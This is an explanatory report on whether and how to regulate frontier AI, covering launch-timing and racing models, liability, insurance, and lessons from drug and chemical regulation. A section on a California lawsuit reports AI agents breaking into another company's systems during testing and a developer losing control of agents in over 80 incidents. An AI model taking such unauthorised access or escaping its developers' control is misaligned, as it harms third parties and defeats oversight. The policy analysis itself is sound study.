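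Bostrom deliberately counts only people alive today in this calculation and leaves future generations for later work. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival would compare the gain in safety with the chance of extinction from other causes, as Binder (2021) does in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. If that chance were a hypothetical 0.1 percent a year, the same safety progress would justify waiting until the risk from AI fell to about 1 percent instead of 20 percent.

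In his fuller models, Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the actual system. In many of his scenarios, people should therefore develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth." If better medicine were about to make people live much longer anyway, fewer people would die during a longer wait, and the best launch date could be decades later.

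One of Bostrom's models includes safety tests. The decision-makers don't know whether the initial risk is 1 percent, 99 percent or one of five values in between. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and keep working on it if it keeps failing, rather than to set a launch date in advance. This is close to what a licensing agency would do. But the tests in the model are weak. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk, so a single pass hardly distinguishes a system with a 10 percent risk, which passes 90 percent of the time, from one with a 20 percent risk, which passes 80 percent of the time. He adds that testing helps only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

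The surgery comparison leaves out the patient's consent. Bostrom explains that old, sick and poor people have reason to want an earlier launch than young and comfortable people do. His model can show what would lengthen the average life, but it doesn't cover who may accept the risk on behalf of those who would rather wait.

### A ceiling on risk and a limit on delay

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines when a regulator can meet both a risk ceiling and a development deadline. The ceiling limits the chance of catastrophe in any month, and the deadline limits how late each new level of ability may arrive. The deadline represents the lead over a rival, who might overtake a developer that waits too long.

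Gan takes most of the example's inputs from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the example, going from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually all mental tasks takes 18 months at full speed, with a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control. The deadline allows 12 more months. The ceiling is about a 4.8 percent chance a month across three companies.

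Without any safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, each halving takes at least 2.9 months, even with all the company's computing power devoted to it. The total is at least about 17 months, which fits within the 30 available. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can bring the danger down to the ceiling within 30 months.

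Gan also describes a plan that works if productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed level. For the first year, the company uses all its computing power for safety research. Because its computing power quadruples in that year, it can then develop new systems at the original pace with an eighth of its capacity instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. At 69 percent productivity, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 percent. Customers get nothing until the 30 months are over, which reduces the value of five years' services by 13 percent. If productivity is between 57 and 69 percent of the assumed level, Gan's results don't show whether both promises can be kept.

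Waiting is worthwhile here only if safety research reduces the danger fast enough, whereas the earlier example required a test that caught enough dangerous systems. Nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces the danger. If it achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the risk, because people spend longer with each dangerous system. In that case, one rule in Gan's example that slows development by a year raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

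The timing of a pause also matters. Assuming that research productivity stays constant, Gan finds that an early pause is best and that pausing in the last two months or so can make things worse, because the existing system is already dangerous by then and little development remains to benefit from new safety knowledge. Bostrom advises pausing late, but he expects safety research to become much more productive once the final system exists, and his pause comes before full deployment. When Gan assumes instead that productivity triples during development and that half of early safety knowledge goes out of date, the best time for a year-long pause moves from the start to about the ninth month.

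Gan describes the inputs as judgments, not estimates. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, far below 75 percent. A lower figure would not change the productivity the regulator needs, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. A more serious problem is that the model assumes someone can measure the monthly chance of catastrophe. The hypothetical developer's testers could not measure it for even one kind of attack.

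### Keeping the power to act later

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, propose what they call radical optionality, in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare to regulate well if it becomes necessary. They argue that AI as important as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what risks it will bring, that governments will have to oversee it in some way, and that building the institutions to do so takes years.

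Winter and Bullock would have developers report safety information to the government and publish what isn't sensitive. Governments would protect whistleblowers, hire experts, pay for better testing and help companies guard their model weights against theft. Winter and Bullock think these measures would barely slow innovation, so the main cost would be public money. They would spend an almost unlimited amount, because they think even a 5 percent chance of improving the outcome would justify the expense.

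The waiting example supports part of this argument. At p = 4 percent, a test that catches only 10 percent of dangerous systems makes waiting worth 18, compared with 20 for releasing the system now, so the regulator should release it. If public investment raises the catch rate to 50 percent, waiting is worth 48.4. The better test therefore raises the value of the regulator's best choice by 28.4, nearly three times the loss from a year's delay. But however well the regulator understands the danger, it gains this only if it has the legal power to delay the release.

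Winter and Bullock reject an "FDA-style licensing regime" for now, partly because they share Dickinson's doubts about how well officials can predict technology. Their approach keeps the government able to regulate future systems, but it may not be able to undo a particular release. If a developer publishes dangerous weights while the government is still hiring experts, the government loses the option that Arrow and Fisher wanted to protect. Winter and Bullock recognize that theft creates the same problem, since a company can delay releasing a dangerous model only if nobody has already stolen it.

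They consider the objection that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them, and answer that elected officials should supervise it. They don't recommend broad new emergency powers, because a government could use control over AI against its opponents. Collecting information and hiring testers give officials less opportunity for abuse than the power to refuse a license does.

One of their suggestions is for legislators to pass a rule now that takes effect only when a specified event occurs. Legislators would still have to choose the event. If it is proof that a model can help with a mass-casualty attack, the hypothetical developer's inconclusive tests would not trigger the rule, and the release would go ahead. If it is a developer's failure to rule out such help, the same tests would trigger the rule and the release would be stopped.

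## Costs that developers pass to others and what liability can recover

The regulator in the earlier example weighed the whole benefit of a release against the whole loss. A developer has reason to weigh only what it will earn and what it will have to pay. The rest of the loss is an external cost, which falls on other people. External costs are a standard economic argument for regulation, but liability is another possible remedy. If courts could make developers pay for the harm they cause, developers might take enough care without needing a license.

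### The developer's threshold and society's

In that example, a release brings a benefit of 100 if the system is safe and a loss of 1,900 if it is dangerous, so society expects to gain as long as the chance of danger is below 5 percent. Suppose the developer keeps 20 percent of the benefit and would bear 1 percent of the loss, through damages and lost business. It then gains 20 if the system is safe and loses 19 if it is dangerous, so it expects to profit as long as the chance of danger is below about 51 percent. If the chance is 10 percent, the developer expects to gain 16.1 while society, including the developer, expects to lose 100. The rest of society as a whole expects to lose 116.1.

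A developer and a regulator can agree about every probability and still reach opposite decisions. If the evidence puts the danger between 1 and 10 percent, it does not settle whether release is good for society, but the developer profits from release anywhere in that range. Under a liberty-first default, the developer's threshold determines whether the system is released.

The gap between the developer's threshold and society's depends on the ratio of the developer's share of the loss to its share of the benefit. A developer that kept 1 percent of the benefit and paid 1 percent of the loss would have the same threshold as society. The table holds the developer's share of the benefit at 20 percent and varies its share of the loss.

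| Share of the loss the developer pays | Chance of danger below which it gains from release |
|---|---|
| 1% | 51% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 10% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 100% | 1% |

The last row shows how a developer can become too cautious. At a 4 percent chance of danger, release is worth 20 to society, but a developer that had to pay the whole loss would expect to lose 56.8. Much of the value of a new technology goes to people who never pay its inventor, such as patients who benefit from research done with an AI model. A developer that publishes its weights for free may keep very little. Making developers pay for all the harm while others get most of the benefit would produce false alarms, even without a regulator.

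The 1 percent figure is invented, and the real share depends on the harm. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, the developer may bear much of the loss through refunds and lost customers. If a model helps start a pandemic, the developer pays only until it goes bankrupt, and its shareholders lose only what they invested. Executives also care about their reputations and would themselves die in a catastrophe that killed everyone. That makes them more careful, but almost all of the about eight billion lives at risk belong to other people.

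### Five developers and one mistake

Developers could release too many dangerous models even if they cared about everyone equally. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider groups in which any one member can take an action that affects everyone, in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose a release would be harmful, five developers are each able to make it, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, so the harmful release happens 41 percent of the time. With ten developers, it happens 65 percent of the time.

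When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, and in 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin did so, expecting that a few would do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The 41 percent figure holds only if the five developers make mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same flawed test, they will be wrong together, and the chance of a harmful release stays at 10 percent. Real developers share some testing methods and read the same research, so the true figure would probably be between 10 and 41 percent. The problem is worst when developers publish weights, because one release gives everyone access even if the other four developers hold back.

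A careful developer can correct for this by asking why its rivals have held back. In one version of the model, Bostrom and colleagues calculate how good an action should look before anyone takes it. Its estimated value should exceed zero by about half the typical error in such estimates when there are two decision-makers, and by the full typical error when there are four. But a company that profits from a release has little reason to follow this stricter standard.

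Licensing would replace the five decisions with one. Even if the regulator erred as often as each developer, the chance of a harmful release would fall from 41 to 10 percent. But it would also block more beneficial releases. If each developer had a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a beneficial release, all five would reject it only once in 100,000 cases, while the regulator would reject it once in ten.

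Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when any one party can veto an action, as the permanent members of the UN Security Council can. If five agencies each had to approve a model, and each had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly refusing, they would block a beneficial release 41 percent of the time. This is a reason to make a single licensing decision rather than require several separate approvals.

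### Racing for a prize

Competition gives developers another reason to take risks, because a developer that spends longer on safety may lose the market to a rival that doesn't. In Gan's racing model, three developers go through the same stage of development as in the risk-ceiling example. Each decides how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Arriving early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any of the three destroys what all of them have at stake.

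When one of three developers speeds up, it gets the better odds of winning, but its rivals bear two-thirds of the added danger to the industry. It will accept another month's delay only if the delay reduces the danger by 33 times as much as the three would require if they chose a common pace. Most of this difference comes from competition for the prize.

| | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
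|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 18 months | 75% |
| One developer slows to the common pace | not given | 57% |
| Common pace, with at most a year's delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Common pace, with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

One developer's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partly. This supports developers' claim that pausing alone would do little, but it isn't a reason to object to a rule that binds everyone. Requiring more safety research is also a weak substitute in the model. If all three developers had to spend 25 percent of their computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, they would race harder, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 54 percent.

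These results illustrate how racing could work but don't measure how dangerous it is. The 18 months and the 75 percent are the same inputs as in the risk-ceiling example, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability. If racing has a 25 percent chance of causing catastrophe, the common pace lowers that chance to 3.8 percent, and the contest explains less than half of the gap on average. The common pace is also the best one only for the developers. It doesn't account for customers, who lose when progress is slow, or for everyone outside the industry whom a catastrophe would hurt.

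In one surprising result, developers would voluntarily slow to the common pace if each immediately published every discovery about capability, since nobody could get ahead. Gan notes that in practice publication comes late, leaves out private research, and helps foreign rivals. Openness could therefore weaken the race, but it could also worsen the unilateralist's curse if the published discoveries are themselves dangerous.

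### Why the people at risk cannot buy safety

In "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960), the economist Ronald Coase argued that people can sometimes deal with external costs by bargaining. If rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, they will reach an efficient agreement no matter who holds the right at the start.

At a 10 percent chance of danger, the developer expects to gain 16.1 from release and everyone else expects to lose 116.1. If the developer has the right to release, the others could pay it 50 to hold the model back, and both sides would be better off. If the others have the right to stop the release, the developer can't offer them enough to agree to it. The model stays off the market under either default, and the default only determines whether the others pay the developer.

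This works best when the people at risk already deal with the people who create the risk. *Environmental Risk Management Through Insurance* uses the example of workers who demand higher wages for dangerous jobs, which gives employers a reason to make the jobs safer. Such agreements don't arise automatically when accidents hurt third parties. A hospital that buys an AI model can insist on a warranty, but a commuter whom the model endangers has no contract with the developer.

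Billions of people could not negotiate with a developer. Under the liberty-first default, each would be tempted to let others pay the developer to keep the model off the market. If each person had a veto, anyone could hold out for a larger payment. They would also disagree about the danger when the tests were inconclusive, so they wouldn't know what a fair price was. A government could bargain for its citizens by paying the developer to wait, but it would first have to judge the danger, just as a licensing agency does.

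The choice of default matters much more for powerful AI than it would in Coase's ideal conditions, because people at risk can't bargain their way out of a bad rule.

### When liability works better than regulation

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or safety regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

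The case for liability is stronger when a company understands its activity better than officials do. A developer usually knows more about how it trained a model and which safeguards would be cheap to add, which is a reason to let it choose the safeguards and pay if they fail. But a government may know more about what prevents terrorists from making a weapon, and some of that knowledge is secret. For the hypothetical model, neither side knows how likely an attack is. The developer's knowledge therefore gives some support to liability, but not enough to settle the matter.

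Whether a developer can pay damages depends on the size of the harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists several influences that distort AI developers' decisions, including the race for market share and overconfidence at young companies. The list doesn't include inability to pay damages, and the largest developers could probably pay for many serious accidents. But if courts valued each death at $10 million, a million deaths would cost $10 trillion, which no developer could pay. Once an accident is large enough to bankrupt a developer, the developer would pay no more for one ten times worse.

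Developers may also avoid paying damages because victims can't prove who was responsible. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that secrecy about how developers test and manage their systems makes liability hard to establish. An attacker might also have used several models. If five models from different developers were equally likely to have provided the crucial help, the chance that any one developer was responsible would be only 20 percent, and a court that required more than 50 percent would hold none of them liable. Courts could instead make each developer pay a fifth of the damages, but they would still need evidence that one of the five models had contributed.

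Liability costs less to run than licensing when accidents are rare, because courts act only after someone is hurt, while a licensing agency has to examine every covered model, including the harmless ones. Still, with only a handful of companies to supervise, the agency's budget could be small compared with what developers spend on training. The larger drawback of licensing is that it delays useful models.

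Shavell concluded that liability suits the risks that typically lead to lawsuits, while large hazards to health or the environment often need direct regulation. AI creates both kinds of risk. Liability can deal with a faulty medical transcription, because the victim is known and a company can pay. It works badly for a mass-casualty attack that uses a model with published weights. That supports regulating the second kind of risk in advance, though this could be done through safety standards instead of a license.

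### Strict liability and damages for near misses

American courts can find a defendant careless even if it followed industry custom. As Kierans and colleagues recount, a court in 1932 found a tugboat's owner at fault for not carrying a working radio receiver, although most tugs had none, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. A court could similarly find an AI developer careless for skipping a cheap test that its rivals also skipped. But the victims would have to know about the test and show that it would have prevented the harm.

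Strict liability would make that unnecessary. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay for the magazine Noema, law professor Weil compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The law already makes people pay for harm from such activities even if they were careful. Weil recognizes that strict liability fails when the damages would exceed the company's assets and any insurance it could buy.

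To solve that problem, Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes punitive damages, meaning payments beyond the victims' losses. Courts would impose them after accidents small enough to compensate, to make developers pay for the catastrophes they had risked. Suppose a release has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing the $10 trillion loss, so the expected loss is $1 billion. If the release also has a one-in-ten chance of causing a small accident of a related kind, a court could add $10 billion to the damages for that accident. Before the release, the developer would then expect to pay $1 billion in punitive damages, which equals the expected loss from the catastrophe.

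The scheme depends on how often near misses occur. If the small accident had only a one-in-1,000 chance of happening, the court would have to add $1 trillion, and the developer would again be unable to pay. Weil concedes that the approach would not work very well if decision-makers expected few near misses.

Developers might also prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. In the example, a developer that reduced the chance of a small accident from one in ten to one in 100 would cut its expected punitive damages by 90 percent. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts this objection and answers that courts should concentrate punitive damages on accidents whose prevention would also reduce the larger risk. That is sensible, but a court would need to know how the two risks are connected and, like a licensing agency,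 estimate the chance of catastrophe, although it would at least have some evidence from the accident.

Current American law greatly limits punitive damages, so Weil's plan would require legal changes. The plan also includes insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities (Harvard College, 2026). Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments set up proper regulation. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability directly addresses the risks developers create for other people. He is right about the purpose of liability, but a payment can change a developer's decision only if the developer expects that a court could collect it.

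The Future of Life Institute's model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would impose strict liability on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Liability would apply if a model caused at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, significant disruption to critical infrastructure or at least $1 billion in property damage, in one event or over 12 months. Developers could not use contracts to pass the cost to smaller firms. A developer that published a model's weights would remain liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years, including those involving modified versions.

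The bill differs from Weil's proposal in that an accident that killed 20 people would usually fall below the bill's limits, even if it revealed that the developer had risked killing millions. The victims would then have to rely on existing law.

### Insurers and private certifiers

If developers had to buy insurance, insurers would have a reason to examine the developers' models before anyone was hurt. They could charge more for dangerous models, inspect safeguards, pay for safety research, or refuse coverage. But insurance can make developers less careful, because the insurer pays for part of the damage. Trout asks when the insurers' efforts outweigh this effect, and cites failures in other industries where insurers underpriced coverage to win customers or encouraged only superficial compliance.

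Trout, who works for an AI underwriting company, thinks insurance could reduce harm most in catastrophic accidents that mainly affect people other than customers, because the market gives companies too little reason to prevent them. He doesn't expect this to happen without government action. He suggests requiring the major developers to insure against catastrophes through one specialized insurer, preferably a mutual, which its policyholders own. An insurer owned by a single developer would not satisfy the requirement. Each developer in a mutual would help pay for its rivals' accidents, which would give it a reason to monitor those rivals.

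If no developer could release a model without this coverage, the insurer would in effect issue licenses. It would have to decide what to do about the hypothetical developer's inconclusive tests, and its refusal would delay the release just as an agency's would. The coverage would also be limited. The United States caps the nuclear industry's liability at the maximum insurance available to it, but as Kierans and colleagues point out, the cap doesn't limit the damage an accident can do. Victims or taxpayers bear whatever the insurance doesn't cover.

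In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball proposes that governments authorize private bodies to certify developers that meet a high standard of care. Certification would be voluntary, but developers that obtained it would gain protection from tort suits over their customers' misuse of their models. The certifiers would compete on cost and methods, with safeguards to stop them from competing by lowering their standards.

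This would probably give developers better safety advice than a court could give them years later. But an attack by a user is the kind of misuse the protection covers, so families of the dead commuters might be unable to sue a certified developer. If the developer in the earlier example no longer paid any of the loss, it would gain from releasing a system with any chance of being safe, unless the certifier stopped it. The certifier would have to provide all the caution that the threat of damages had provided.

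The value of the protection also depends on how much liability developers would otherwise face. If courts rarely make developers pay, few will accept costly inspections to avoid being sued. A strict liability law like the one the Future of Life Institute proposes would make Ball's offer more attractive, even though the two proposals take opposite positions on who should be able to sue.

### California's suit against OpenAI

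On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI after its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during testing in July. The case will test how much existing law can do. Florida had already sued OpenAI over alleged harm to ChatGPT users, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The California case is closer to the problem of external costs because Hugging Face was a third party.

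In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta argues that people who rely on internet-connected computers should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that its testing is a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a community shares.

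The state wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), it also seeks any profits from the alleged violations, the return of improperly obtained money, and $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation. The penalties could be trivial or large, depending on how the court counts violations. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If each counted as one violation, the penalties would total about $400,000. They could be far higher if the court counted every person who received a misleading statement. A court order or the loss of profits would probably matter more to the company than the penalties.

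The suit also shows that liability depends heavily on information the defendant controls. Bonta says OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents and answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents. A transparency rule could make such cases easier to bring, but a license for public release would not have covered the tests.

An OpenAI spokesperson said California's lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If that is true, it is a reason to adopt general rules that set the same testing requirements for all of these labs, which a court order against one company would do only indirectly.

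## What other technologies show about the two defaults

California's suit may take years to show how well existing law controls AI developers, but older technologies have longer records. American drug companies could once sell a new medicine without permission, but now they need it. For chemicals, the United States and Europe chose different rules about who must supply the evidence. These histories show some of the disadvantages of each default, although other things always changed along with the rules.

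### How American drugs came to need approval

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the federal government inspect drugs already on sale and remove bad ones. Carpenter and Ezell note that it gave officials no veto over new drugs, although an earlier law had created a similar power over vaccines. In 1937 a company dissolved sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug, in a poisonous solvent and sold the mixture without testing its safety. The mixture killed over 100 people, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Selling an untested drug was legal, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to seize the product for mislabeling, because the company called it an elixir and it lacked the alcohol that an elixir had to contain.

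A simple animal test would have revealed the danger, and the evidence was missing only because nobody was required to look for it. In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The FDA had at most 180 days to refuse, and if it did nothing, the company could sell the drug.

The best-known test of the 1938 law was thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women in Europe took. In 1960, an American company applied to sell it. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept asking for more data, partly because of reports of nerve damage. Meanwhile, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application.

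Kelsey's delay in approving thalidomide protected American children because evidence of harm arrived in the meantime from countries that had allowed the drug. People often cite the case as proof that strict rules work, but an article from the Cato Institute (2024) points out that the FDA had not rejected thalidomide and might have approved it eventually. The article also quotes drug researchers who believe, perhaps rightly, that even the stricter law Congress passed in 1962 would not have kept the drug out. A country that delays an AI model could also learn from harm elsewhere, but not if every country waits, and delay would not protect it from a pandemic that began abroad.

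The 1962 law, known as the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, tightened a default for new drugs that was already precautionary. It required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. It also removed the time limit after which a drug was approved if the FDA had not objected, and gave the FDA control over how companies tested drugs on people.

### What the 1962 law cost

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure whether patients gained from the 1962 law. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (single-formula drugs that nobody had sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the law, Peltzman fitted an equation to data from 1948 to 1962 that predicted the number of new drugs from prescription sales, spending on doctors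 and the number of drugs already available. It predicted about 41 a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole decline to the law.

Losing those drugs would not matter if they were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors would stop prescribing a useless drug once they saw it fail, so its market share would fall. But drugs introduced just before the law had an average market share of 8.3 percent after one year and the same share after four. From changes in price and sales, he estimated that patients had wasted only $0.4 million on each year's new drugs in the drugs' first year. They lost about a hundred times as much in benefits because fewer drugs appeared. Overall, he found that the law cost patients as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases would.

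Peltzman then compared this result with expert opinion. California's list of drugs that its public assistance program would pay for included 43 percent of the drugs from before the law and 29 percent of those from after. The American Medical Association's evaluations supported his result less. By his reading, 20 percent of the earlier drugs and about 10 percent of the later ones were of doubtful effect or no better than something cheaper. He answered that even a deliberately exaggerated estimate of this waste was only about a third of the new drugs' benefits.

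The weakest part of Peltzman's study is the assumption that doctors find out within four years whether a drug works. Patients often recover on their own or feel better after taking a dummy pill, which is why researchers run controlled trials. A useless drug could therefore keep its customers. The FDA later reviewed drugs introduced under the 1938 law, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. That review included combinations of existing drugs, which Peltzman mostly left out.

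He also left safety out of this calculation. It counts the benefits people lost through false alarms but not the injuries they avoided, so it can't show that the law did more harm than good.

The cause of the decline is uncertain too. The number of new drugs had fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman's equation attributes that fall to market conditions, but he fitted it to only 15 years of data. It could have missed other causes, such as companies becoming more careful after thalidomide. As a rough check, he compared the United States with Britain. American companies introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as British ones in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971. This suggests that something specific to the United States had a large effect. But the comparison is imperfect, because Britain began its own safety reviews in 1964 and British companies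 also developed drugs for the American market.

*Peltzman Revisited* looks at two more recent cases. Easier approval of generic drugs after 2017 discouraged some innovation, but patients gained more from lower prices than they lost. Faster approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 had very large net benefits. The vaccine makers still had to run large trials and get permission, so the second case shows that a licensing agency can move quickly when delay is harmful, not that the agency was unnecessary.

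Peltzman's study suggests that a strict license can keep many good products off the market. But he measured the effect of adding a proof-of-effectiveness requirement to an existing safety license. An AI license limited to catastrophic risk would not require developers to prove that a model is useful, so it should block fewer harmless products.

### How strict a drug trial should be

A useless drug can look effective in a trial by luck. Regulators ordinarily accept a 2.5 percent chance of this, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated what chance of this error would minimize overall harm to patients. They later published a journal version with Leah Isakov.

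Their method measures both errors on one scale, where zero is perfect health and one is death. Approving a useless drug exposes each patient to side effects, which count as a loss of 0.07. Rejecting a drug that works leaves each patient with the disease, so the loss depends on how much death and disability the disease causes. They also count harm during the trial, to the volunteers who take the drug if it is useless and to everyone else waiting for it if it works. They then choose the number of volunteers and the pass mark that minimize the total harm.

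| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving a useless drug | Volunteers in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

For pancreatic cancer, wrongly rejecting a drug does about ten times as much harm per patient as wrongly approving one, so regulators should accept smaller trials and weaker evidence. For prostate cancer, wrongly approving a drug is slightly worse, so they should demand more evidence than they do now.

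FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) used these results to argue that the FDA is far too conservative, and that people who die waiting for good drugs lie in an "invisible graveyard". The results for 20 of the 25 diseases in the study support that view. For the other five, which include diabetes and breast cancer, the results favor stricter trials than the standard. All 25 diseases are leading causes of death, and the same method would usually favor even stricter trials for milder diseases.

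The exact percentages depend on rough assumptions. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that every drug has an even chance of working and that side effects are the same for every disease, although some cancer drugs are far more toxic than others. The FDA has not adopted their approach. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a January post on a statistics blog, noted that the agency's new draft guidance still begins with designing trials around the usual false-positive rate.

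The calculation supports Feinberg's view that the strength of evidence required should depend on the stakes. It is harder to apply to AI because it assumes that the same patients bear both errors, as they do with drugs. Someone dying of pancreatic cancer may risk side effects for a chance of living longer. But if the hypothetical model would help that patient and might also help an attacker, the severity of the cancer is no reason for commuters to accept the danger. A regulator using this method would have to add the commuters' possible deaths to the harm from wrong approval, and could end up with a much stricter test.

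### Chemicals and the missing data

When Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976, about 62,000 chemicals were already in use, and the law let them stay on sale. To restrict one, the EPA had to show that it posed an unreasonable risk and choose the least burdensome restriction that would address that risk. The agency often lacked the data to show this, and before it could make a company test a chemical, it usually had to show that the chemical might be dangerous or that many people were exposed to it. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the EPA had required tests of fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals and restricted only five.

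Letting companies continue selling untested chemicals by default helped keep the evidence of harm inconclusive, because a company that tested its own chemical might give the EPA grounds to restrict it.

The EPA's attempt to ban asbestos shows how heavy the agency's burden was even when it had plenty of evidence. According to *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, a panel appointed by the EPA had reviewed over a hundred studies, and the agency concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure. It banned almost all asbestos products in 1989, but a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991. The judges did not dispute that asbestos is dangerous, but they objected that the EPA had not properly considered milder measures and had accepted very high costs for each life saved. They also objected that it had not examined whether substitutes might be worse, for example whether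 cars with asbestos-free brakes might have more accidents.

The court was right to ask about substitutes, and Sunstein would have asked too. But requiring the agency to compare alternatives for product after product made a ban nearly impossible. Rothschild (2024), in the Harvard Environmental Law Review, writes that people long considered the 1976 law a "dead letter" and that the EPA never again tried to ban a chemical under it. Congress eventually rewrote the law. An AI agency with the power to block dangerous models could face the same problem if it had to prove that no milder measure would work.

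The Supreme Court's 1980 benzene decision is closer to a case of inconclusive evidence. Benzene causes leukemia in workers who breathe a lot of it, but nobody knew how dangerous it was at 10 parts per million, the legal limit. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit to 1 part per million, reasoning that no level was known to be safe. The Court struck down the new limit. In the main opinion, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that OSHA first had to show that exposure at the old limit more likely than not posed a significant risk.

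Stevens required OSHA to show that the risk was probably big enough to be significant, not that a worker would probably get leukemia. He suggested that a one-in-a-thousand chance of death could well be significant and that a one-in-a-billion chance could not. He also let the agency use cautious assumptions. This standard can still fail when estimates vary widely, as in the earlier example of ten advisers, where most thought the risk was low but their average estimate was four times the limit.

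OSHA made new estimates of the risk and adopted the same limit in 1987. Requiring the agency to quantify the risk improved the evidence. But the delay put workers at greater risk, because for most of a decade they could legally breathe ten times as much benzene as the final rule allowed.

### No data, no market

The European Union took a different approach with REACH, a chemicals regulation that took effect in 2007. Any company that makes or imports at least one metric ton of a chemical a year must register it and submit safety data, with more data required for larger amounts. The regulation calls this "no data, no market." It also covers chemicals that were already on sale, although companies had until 2018 to register some of them. By then, companies had registered more than 20,000 chemicals.

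When a company registers a chemical, the European Chemicals Agency checks that the file is complete but does not license the chemical. The company can normally start production if it hears no objection within three weeks. For most chemicals, the authorities must show an unacceptable risk before they can restrict use. The burden of proof moves to the company only for chemicals on a list of especially hazardous ones. To keep using one of these, a company must show that it controls the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

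The United States amended its chemical safety law in 2016. The EPA can now order tests without first showing that a chemical may be dangerous, and it must ignore cost when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable. Congress also dropped the requirement that the agency choose the least burdensome restriction.

| Law | Existing chemicals while evidence is unclear | Who must supply data |
|---|---|---|
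| United States, 1976 | Stay on sale | Companies, but only if the EPA could justify a test order |
| European Union, 2007 | Stay on sale if companies register them | Companies, as a condition of sale |
| United States, since 2016 | Stay on sale while the EPA evaluates them | Companies, when the EPA orders tests |

Even under the new law, the EPA did not ban chrysotile, the last type of asbestos that American companies still imported, until March 2024.

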